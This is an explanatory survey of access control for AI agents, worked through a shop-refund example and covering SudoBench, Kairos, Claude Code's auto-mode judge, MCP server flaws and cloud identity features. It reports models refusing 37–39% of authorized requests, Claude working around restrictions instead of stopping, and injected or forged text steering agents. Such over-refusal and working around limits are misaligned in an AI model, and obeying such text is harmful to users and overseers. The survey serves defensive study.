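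Sapien's policy writer receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation because, as Tiffany and colleagues put it, "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". Suppose the shop asked a model to infer its refund rules from old support emails. A customer could send several emails claiming that managers always approve $900 for late parcels, and the model might turn this claim into a valid `permit` policy that could pass all the generic checks. The policy would apply to every late parcel, whereas a false approval in Maya's inbox threatens only one refund.

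Tool descriptions carry a similar risk because AgentCore and the autoformalization pipeline both generate policies from them. If an outside company writes a tool's description, the shop should review it before the model reads it.

Outside text can also make a policy too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that after a defense learned a rule from a single planted attack, the number of legitimate tasks an agent completed fell from 50 out of 50 to 18. The defense still blocked the original attack.

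The shop can guard against both problems by checking every new draft against two bounds:

ordinary refunds ⊆ new policy ⊆ old policy

If the draft permits something the old policy denied, or blocks a refund that Maya's customers should be able to get, the shop can send the solver's counterexample to a manager, who decides whether to accept the change.

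## Tests of models that make the access decision

When a model only drafts the shop's policy, a solver can check the draft before it affects any refund. If the shop instead had a model judge each request as it arrives, the model would be the policy decision point, and the solver would have no formula to check.

### Why use a model

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp works but is a different green from the one in the website's photograph. The shop's rules cover only damaged and late parcels. An engineer could add a rule about colors, but it wouldn't help when the next complaint is about something else. A model could read the email and the product page and judge whether the shop would normally accept such a complaint.

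Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that fixed rules miss the relationships, setting and purpose behind a request. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask for a summary of the same financial report. The manager gets the figures, and the analyst gets an overview without client names. An attribute-based policy could tell the two people apart by their clearance, but it couldn't write a summary that reveals only what the analyst may know. They propose a separate reasoning engine for these decisions because prompt injection can mislead the agent's own model, but they report no tests.

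People also make access decisions badly. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions, such as whether an app may use the camera. Models agreed with the majority's choice in up to 86% of cases. When users disagreed with the model, they came to prefer its choice 49% of the time after seeing its reasons. But agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to trick the model.

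### LLMAC

In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (February 2026) proposed replacing role-based, attribute-based and owner-controlled access with a single model. They used seven rules for a homework system, one of which forbids grading until there are at least two reviews. Software generated 10,000 requests and worked out the correct answer to each from the rules. After training on a tenth of this data, Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, decided 98.5% of the test requests correctly. The attribute-based system they built for comparison decided 58.5% correctly.

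This is weak evidence against ABAC. The correct answers came from written rules, so a program that evaluated those rules would score 100%. The attribute-based system got every grading request wrong, but XACML and Cedar can both test for "at least two reviews" if the server supplies the number. The model gave the wrong answer on about 8% of requests to replace homework.

The model also explains its decisions, which Zisad and Hasan consider a major advantage. One sample explanation, "Homework already submitted or user not the author", doesn't show the student which of the two was the problem.

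The tests included no adversaries, and the paper leaves prompt injection to future work. The seven rules also covered every request in the tests, so the tests didn't show how well a model handles requests that the rules don't cover, which is the main reason for using one.

A model can instead apply a written policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports encouraging results from giving an open-weight model explicit policy guidance and facts in a standard form. It still recommends keeping the policy separate from the model so that people can test and audit the policy.

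### Scoring risk and uncertainty

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, designed a system for tasks that no existing policy covers. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its goal to an authorization service.
2. A model reads the goal, some security principles, and a list of tools, each with a risk score that the company has assigned.
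3. The model writes a set of permissions for the task. It also gives the task a risk score, R, and estimates its own uncertainty, v, from 0 to 1.
4. The service asks a person to approve the permissions if either number is above its threshold. Otherwise it issues a short-lived token.

The rule for asking a person is:

R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

The simplest choice for R is the highest score among the tools the task needs. In one example, an agent requests permission to isolate a compromised database. The firewall tool scores 9.5 out of 10 and the model's uncertainty is 0.75. These exceed the thresholds of 8 and 0.6, so the request goes to a security analyst. In another example, an agent requests permission to post a count of new sales leads. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, so the service approves the request automatically. Fleming and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations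 and ran no experiments.

The design would suit refunds poorly because it gives each tool one risk score, so a $12 refund and a $900 refund would score the same. Low uncertainty also helps a request avoid human review, so an overconfident model could get its own mistakes approved. Fleming and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty by running the model several times, or asking several models, and comparing the answers. This is better than asking a model how sure it is, but the answers would still agree if a false email misled every run in the same way. Fleming and colleagues list prompt injection against the two scores as an open problem.

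### Four runtimes that leave the decision to the model

Siu, Shi and colleagues tested models with content that an adversary might have written (*SUDOBENCH*, November 2026). They first audited four related open-source runtimes that connect agents to chat channels and tools, to find out what information each runtime gives the model about a message's sender.

| Runtime | What the model learns about the sender | What the runtime checks |
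|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Nothing | Whether the sender may use tools reserved for the owner |
| NemoClaw | Nothing | Which chats may reach the agent |
| SecLawAI | A chat number and a first name | No check found |
| IronClaw | Nothing | Tenant and ownership |

The first name in SecLawAI comes from the messaging app Telegram, where users can change it freely. IronClaw keeps a stable identifier for each user but drops it before sending the message to the model. The audit found nothing in any of the four that checks a tool call against the user's permissions or the source of the content that caused it. OpenClaw's developers chose this design because they expect one trusted person to use each agent.

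If the shop connected a shared support channel to such a runtime, the model would have to decide whether a refund request was legitimate without knowing if Maya or a warehouse clerk had sent it.

### The paired scenarios

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same user prompt, document and tool but differ in one field supplied by the runtime. The model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo contains a request for the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The runtime attributes the memo to the firm's head of strategy in one scenario and to an unverified outsider in the other.

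There are three families of 45 pairs:

| Family | Who asks for the action | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A verified user | Whether that user has the permission |
| Source label | A document | Whether its author is a verified colleague |
| Scope check | A document by a verified colleague | Whether the session's permissions cover the action |

The main measure is "joint pass", the share of pairs in which the model gets both halves right. A model that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero.

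Siu and colleagues compared five conditions:

- **No context:** the model gets the same input in both halves, as it would in the audited runtimes.
- **Source label:** each tool result names its author and states whether the runtime verified that author.
- **Capability list:** the prompt lists the actions the session permits.
- **Both:** the model gets the source labels and the list.
- **Both, with a perfect block:** an external check also stops every unauthorized call.

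They calculated the last condition from the results of the fourth, since a check that only blocks calls doesn't change what the model attempts. These are the average joint pass rates for ten models:

| Family | No context | Source label | Capability list | Both | Both, with a perfect block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | 4.9% | 6.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 68.9% |
| Source label | 6.2% | 49.6% | 35.8% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
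| Scope check | 6.2% | 4.9% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| All | 5.8% | 20.1% | 45.9% | 49.3% | 62.9% |

The 5.8% pass rate without context reflects chance, because a model can pass only by answering the same input two different ways. Without context, models carried out both halves of 55% of pairs. Giving them the relevant fact helped a lot, but extra facts could distract them. On the source-label family, six of the ten models did worse with both kinds of context than with source labels alone.

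### Authorized requests that the models didn't carry out

Context mainly helped the models refuse unauthorized requests. With both kinds of context, they refused 86% of these requests, up from 40%. But in every condition, they failed to carry out 37% to 39% of authorized requests.

An external block can't fix this. The gateway can deny a $900 refund that the model calls for, but if the model refuses to issue the correct $120 refund, the gateway receives no call to permit. This is why joint pass reaches only 63% with a perfect block.

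Siu and colleagues had another model classify 500 of these failures. In 22%, the agent objected that the data was sensitive, for example because it concerned staff, even though the request was authorized. In 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although the runtime had not reported this. The rest had other causes, such as confusion about the task, or no clear cause. When the agent had both kinds of context, 15% of failures occurred because it reached the test's five-turn limit, sometimes after trying to read a file that the test didn't supply. The rate of deliberate refusals is therefore lower than 37%.

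The models differed widely. In this table, the middle column also gives the joint pass rate that each model would reach with a perfect block:

| Model | Authorized requests completed, no context | Authorized requests completed, both | Joint pass, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.1% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 69.6% | 65.9% | 59.3% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
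| Kimi K2.6 | 60.7% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.9% | 60.0% | 52.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 74.8% | 73.3% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 71.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.5% | 78.5% | 17.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 have low joint pass rates for opposite reasons. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorized request but completed only a third of the authorized ones, a problem that a gateway would not fix. Grok 4.20 completed most authorized requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorized ones, so a gateway would help it a great deal.

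In a separate test, Siu and colleagues added a fake source label or a fake grant of permission to documents. The models obeyed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 fake permissions, while six models accepted no forgeries. The forgeries were simple. Each model had only 15 runs of each kind, so even a model that never obeyed could have a true failure rate of up to 18% for either kind.

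The pattern also appeared in 45 pairs set in a hospital, where models carried out neither half of 35% to 42% of pairs. The correct answers in the source-label family depend on the firm's rule that a verified colleague may give the agent a task through a document. If only Maya may give the shop's agent tasks, the agent should refuse tasks given through a document, whoever wrote it.

The tests took place in April and May 2026, so they don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

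### A model that checks another model's calls

In SudoBench, the same model does the task and decides what is allowed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model can check the tool calls instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing those in the current project, and a model that judges the rest. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read, so the agent can't use its explanations to justify a call, and instructions in a malicious web page don't reach the model directly.

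In tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A judge at the shop could make the same mistake by treating "deal with this customer's email" as permission for any refund the customer asks for.

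Human approval may be less reliable than a model's decision. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and people might be more careful with their own projects than in a test. But the result is a problem for any design that sends its hardest cases to a person, including the one by Fleming and colleagues.

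A model can also choose an agent's permissions before a task starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026) compared Claude Haiku with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained for the purpose. Haiku left out at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large could be the safer choice if the system can tolerate more interrupted tasks, but only Haiku could handle more than 84% of tasks automatically.

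### Asking a model only about the unclear cases

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, published in October 2026, use a written policy for the clear cases and a model for the others. Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in a virtual machine and intercepts its effects on the outside world, such as file changes and network requests. The policy gives one of three results:

- **Refuse** if one of the operator's rules forbids the effect.
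- **Release** if the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data.
- **Defer** in every other case.

A separate model decides the deferred cases, though the operator could assign them to a person. The model can't overturn a refusal, so its mistakes have a limit:

released effects ⊆ effects the policy releases ∪ effects the policy defers

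At the shop, the policy could release the $120 refund on order 4471, refuse any refund above the agent's $150 ceiling, and defer a $20 refund for the lamp in the wrong green. This relaxes the no-widening rule because a model can turn "review" into "permit", but it still can't turn a denial into a permit.

Deferral also lets Kairos wait for more evidence. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Some projects need such scripts, so the policy defers the change, and Kairos applies it to a temporary copy while the agent continues. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy denies that request, and the model can discard the script because of the attempt. A monitor that could only permit or deny would have to judge the script before it ran.

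Kairos can delay the decision on a network request only when the agent can continue without the answer. It holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the model later refuses the request, Kairos tells the agent that the request never happened. When the agent needs the answer to continue, the model has to decide immediately.

These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the judge:

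| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | About the same as with the model | 42.7% |
| Kairos, with a model deciding deferred effects | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and the model allowed the legitimate work that the policy alone would have blocked. In the runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects itself, and the model wrongly refused only one of those it decided.

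In one harder test, an attacker rewrote its text over six rounds to get past Kairos, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defense. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. In another, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent with Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defense, partly because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still holding.

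Like ToolFence, Kairos traces a value by looking for an exact match in trusted content, so it can't trace the $60 when Maya asks for a refund of half of order 4471. But if the policy required a trusted source for the amount, Kairos would defer the refund instead of refusing it, and the model could then approve the refund.

The benchmarks used simulated tools. Hempel and colleagues also left out all rules that refuse an effect outright, because those rules might have blocked the test attacks by design. The results therefore measure the model's judgment on everything the policy deferred to it, but not how well such rules would contain its mistakes.

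In *ActGov* (2026), the model only classifies facts, such as whether a value came from the user or an email, and written rules make the decision. This keeps the decision step predictable, but a wrong classification can still lead the rules to permit a call that should be blocked.

If the shop sets firm limits on the cases it leaves to a model, it can calculate the most that the model's mistakes could cost. Suppose the policy leaves to the model only refunds of up to $30 for complaints that no rule covers, and the server allows at most ten a day. Even if customers deceived the model every time, the shop would lose at most $300 a day.

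## What frameworks, platforms and incidents show

A daily limit on refunds works only if every refund call passes through the software that enforces it. Several widely used agent frameworks include no such software, and many of the servers that agents call don't check who is calling. The large cloud platforms have started to add some of the missing parts.

### Four frameworks and four threats

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked what an agent could still do if an attacker controlled everything its model wrote. They considered four threats:

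- **Confused deputy:** injected text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds.
- **Stolen token:** an attacker copies an access token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Escalation:** injected text leads an agent to use a tool or permission that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its part of the task requires.

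They rated the default settings of three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules in MCP's July 2026 specification.

| System | How they examined it | Confused deputy | Stolen token | Escalation | Compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
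| AutoGen | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| MCP | Read the specification | Vulnerable | Partly protected | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

MCP does better on stolen tokens because each token is valid for only one server, although a thief could still use it there.

Only the LangGraph ratings come from running the software. The ratings describe a missing feature rather than a bug. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and a developer can put a tool gateway in front of any of them, but one who doesn't know about the gap may leave it open. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit don't check each call's arguments by default. The SudoBench audit found a similar gap in four other runtimes.

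No existing standard fills the gap alone. Token exchange can record who delegated to whom, and Macaroons and Biscuits let each holder narrow what a token permits. Other standards tie a token to the program that received it, so that a thief can't use it. By Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of nine standards and token formats, none does all of this and also handles revocation, logging and replacing old keys.

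### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi therefore combined these methods in a broker, a small program through which every delegation and tool call must pass. For Maya's refund, it would work like this:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a cryptographic credential that belongs to the process it runs in.
2. Maya's login provides the authority for the first token. When the support agent hands the payout to a payments agent, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that covers only the payout and works only for the payments agent.
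3. Before each tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, whether the right agent is presenting it, and whether the call is within its limits. No model takes part in the decision.
4. If the shop revokes a token, every token derived from it stops working too.

The broker blocked all four threats and 11 direct attacks on its design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity credential, so the shop would have to protect those credentials too.

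The researchers also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do. They generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with an ordinary unrestricted token, and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

Both numbers follow largely from the setup. An unrestricted token gives access to everything in the environment, while the broker limits a sub-agent to its assigned task, which was small in these scenarios. If a task needed 200 actions, a compromised sub-agent could misuse all 200. The useful finding is that, with the broker, a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and no longer grows with the number of systems the company connects.

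The broker's success against the confused deputy has the same limit, because it stops only misuse that falls outside the token's terms. If Maya's broad request gives the agent a token for any refund up to $150, a false email could still lead the agent to refund the customer $140. The broker defines an action only by its tool and resource, so it wouldn't distinguish a $12 refund on order 4471 from a $120 one unless the shop added the amount to the token's limits.

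Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took about 5.4 microseconds. Running the broker on a separate machine would add network delay.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, connected the broker to any of the frameworks, or tested it with a live model.

### What 7,973 MCP servers check

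The broker assumes that somebody has already verified who is calling, but on many MCP servers nobody does. Wei and Xiong cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University and Central South University. The team used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 replied correctly.

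| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so an open server isn't necessarily dangerous. A fixed key is weak support for an attribute-based policy because it shows that the caller has the key, but not whether the caller is Maya, her agent or someone who found the key in a log file.

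OAuth can supply those facts, so the team tested servers that use it. Their method worked only on servers that let new client software register automatically, a feature that 1,118 of the 2,428 advertised. After removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, they had 119. They found 325 flaws in these servers, with at least one in each, and confirmed every flaw by hand. The work led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

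The servers the team couldn't test included 316 with strict company access controls. These may be better protected than the rest, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

The most common flaws involved automatic registration and appeared on 96.6% of the 119 servers. Some servers didn't restrict where a newly registered client could receive the result of a login. Others accepted the name of a client that had never registered. Either flaw can mislead a policy that relies on a token's attributes. If Maya approves a login request from an impostor, the impostor may receive a genuine token with her role and her $200 limit. If the authorization server accepts the name "support-agent" without checking it, the policy may treat a stranger's software as the shop's own agent. The token carrying the forged attribute has a valid signature, so the decision point can't detect the forgery.

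### Three cases of misused authority

Researchers found or demonstrated each of the following cases, and the published accounts don't report how much harm, if any, resulted.

Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server that gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use but had set up no authentication, so anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The server used its own database access on behalf of whoever asked. A rule requiring the delegating user to be a verified employee would have stopped this, as long as it also denied requests that named no user. The researchers reported the problem, which was assigned CVE-2025-61510.

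The other two cases appear in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a report that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026. One concerns GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. A user who connected an agent through GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket permission to act for them. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

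Checking the user's permissions wouldn't have helped, because the user was allowed to read the private repository and write to the public one. A task record that named one repository would have blocked access to the others. If the task needed both the private and public repositories, the gateway could have used a secrecy label, as in the rule against emailing outsiders after reading a fraud file.

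In the WhatsApp case, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then changed it to one that led the agent to reveal the user's messages. The NSA says many MCP systems let an approved server change what it does without asking for approval again. The gateway could have prevented the leak by storing a fingerprint of each description when someone reviewed it and refusing to offer a tool whose description no longer matched. A task record listing the permitted recipients would have provided a second check.

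In the GitHub and WhatsApp cases, the user and the permissions were genuine. The missing attributes concerned the task, the data's destination and the tool's version.

### How cloud platforms identify an agent

Microsoft, Google and AWS have all added ways for a rule to distinguish an agent from a person, but they differ in where the agent appears.

Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to manage logins, puts the information in the access token. Microsoft's documentation describes three situations:

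| Situation | Type of subject | Subject's ID (`oid`) | Actor's ID (`azp` or `appid`) | Agent markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for Maya | User | Maya | The agent | Actor is an agent |
| The agent acts on its own | Application | The agent | The agent | Actor and subject are agents |
| The agent uses a user account of its own | User | The agent's account | The agent | Actor is an agent; subject is an agent's account |

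This is close to the delegation token in OAuth's token exchange standard, since a rule can test Maya's identity and the agent's separately. But a rule that tests only the type of subject would mistake an agent with its own account for a person. The markers are also optional claims, so a service shouldn't treat a missing marker as proof that a person is asking. Each marker is a number in a list, such as "3 9 11", where 11 means an agent. A rule that expects the whole field to equal "11" would miss that agent.

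The token can also include the ID of an agent's parent application. Microsoft recommends logging this ID but not basing access on it, because many agents could then get the same access.

Google Cloud makes each agent a separate principal. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that an administrator can allow or deny a particular agent, every agent in a project, or every agent in an organization. A separate boundary policy limits the resources an agent can reach, whatever other permissions it has. The agent's token works only in the environment that Google issued it for, so a stolen token can't be used elsewhere. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both identities. The guide's example rules name only agents and don't show how to write a rule for a pairing of agent and user, such as "this agent may work for support staff but not for the payroll office".

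Google also has a gateway that can check facts about each tool call. According to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, the gateway reads the tool's name from the request and looks up in a registry whether the tool is read-only or destructive. The model can't change those labels during a call, but they are only as accurate as the registered description.

A rule can set a default value for a missing label. In an example from Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, a tool with no label counts as not read-only, which is the safe default for a rule that permits read-only tools. For a rule that forbids destructive tools, the safe default is to count an unlabeled tool as destructive.

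Some of these features are recent. When Hemrajani described them in *What's new in IAM* at Google's 2026 cloud conference, the rules that allow or deny agents were generally available, the boundary was in preview, and a more detailed kind of access policy was still to come. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* now documents that policy, which can check both the tool an agent calls and the destination of the call, so a company could restrict an agent to approved web addresses.

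When a request comes through an MCP server that AWS operates, AWS sets the attribute `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and puts the server's name in a second attribute, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. The request otherwise uses the developer's own credentials. One example policy lets developers and their agents read stored files but denies any deletion that comes through such a server, so developers can still delete files directly.

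These attributes don't identify the agent, so two agents that use the same server look identical unless they have different credentials. A call without the attributes didn't necessarily come from a person, either. Suppose an agent on a developer's laptop can use the AWS command line. If the policy denies a deletion through the MCP server, the agent could try it again from the command line, and that request wouldn't carry the attributes. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A company that relies on these attributes should therefore give the agent separate credentials with fewer permissions.

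A missing attribute can also make an AWS rule too strict. Another of AWS's examples denies operations on EKS, its service for running software in containers, unless the server-name attribute matches the EKS MCP server. In AWS's policy language, a "not equal" test succeeds when the attribute is missing, so the rule would also block employees who use EKS directly.

AWS used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, and companies could deny them to keep agents out. These permissions no longer have any effect, according to AWS's troubleshooting guide, so companies that relied on denying them have to replace those rules with ones that use the new attributes.

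| Question | Microsoft Entra | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a rule recognize an agent? | Markers in the token | The agent is a separate principal | A mark on calls through AWS's own MCP servers |
| Can it identify which agent? | Yes | Yes | Not from the mark |
| Where does the user appear? | As the token's subject | In the logs, beside the agent | As the owner of the credentials |
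| What can it test about the call? | The permissions granted to the agent | The tool, its labels and the destination | The operation, the resource and the MCP server |

These attributes don't include the refund amount, the order value or Maya's current task. The shop can use the platforms to reliably identify its support agent as the source of a request, but its own gateway still has to apply the refund policy.

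### Denials, delays and false blocks

The documents in which Microsoft, Google and AWS introduce these features give no figures on how often the access rules deny a call in practice, how many denials are mistakes, or how much time a check adds.

Dantuluri and Sundi report production delays for scanning content with VotalAI's product, but not for authorization. A first inspection adds about 2 milliseconds to a request, and a full check by a model adds about 190. Anthropic has published a rate of false blocks for Claude Code's auto mode, but that rate measures a model's judgment rather than an attribute-based policy.

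The shop can collect its own figures by running a new policy in log-only mode for a few weeks and having someone like Maya review the calls it would have denied. The review would show legitimate refunds that the policy would block, but much less about attacks, since there may be none in those weeks.

### Government guidance

According to the NSA's report, MCP's security depends on how carefully each developer implements it. The protocol doesn't require a server to link a session to an identity, and it has no way for components to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. It also leaves developers to decide how to renew and revoke tokens. The report cites the November 2025 version of the specification, but authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version.

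Several of its recommendations match the methods in the refund example. The gateway should check each argument against an expected range and the context of the call. It should not pass values of unclear origin between components, a rule that would keep a customer's claim out of the approved sum. Logs should record the exact arguments and the identities involved. The report gives no tests of these measures.

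According to Enterprise Security Tech, joint guidance from government cyber agencies recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and narrow permissions, because a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments that look legitimate in the logs.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project on agents in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks companies how to represent an agent that acts on someone's behalf, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The project would track the source of prompts and data so that policies can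 take it into account.

Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based alternative to XACML, is one of the standards under consideration. It represents users, resources, attributes and groups of policies as a single graph. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can change permissions in response to events. For example, a completed refund could remove the agent's permission to issue another. They do not report any tests of it with agents.

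Galluzzo (2026) reported in November, in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper had received more than 600 formal responses. NIST now offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The center still has to draft a project description, so a tested reference design probably won't be ready soon.

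NIST's *Back to the Future* draws on those comments to describe common mistakes: people share their passwords with agents, companies issue keys that never expire, and developers run agents under their own accounts. In each case, a policy can't distinguish the agent from its user, so it can't limit the agent's access without also limiting the user's. According to the post, people who receive too many approval requests also start to accept them without reading them.

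The NCCoE's first project would cover only agents that a company runs itself. That would include the shop's support agent but not a customer's own agent that asks the shop for a refund. The shop can't assign the customer's agent an identity or inspect its software, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not know that an agent is asking.
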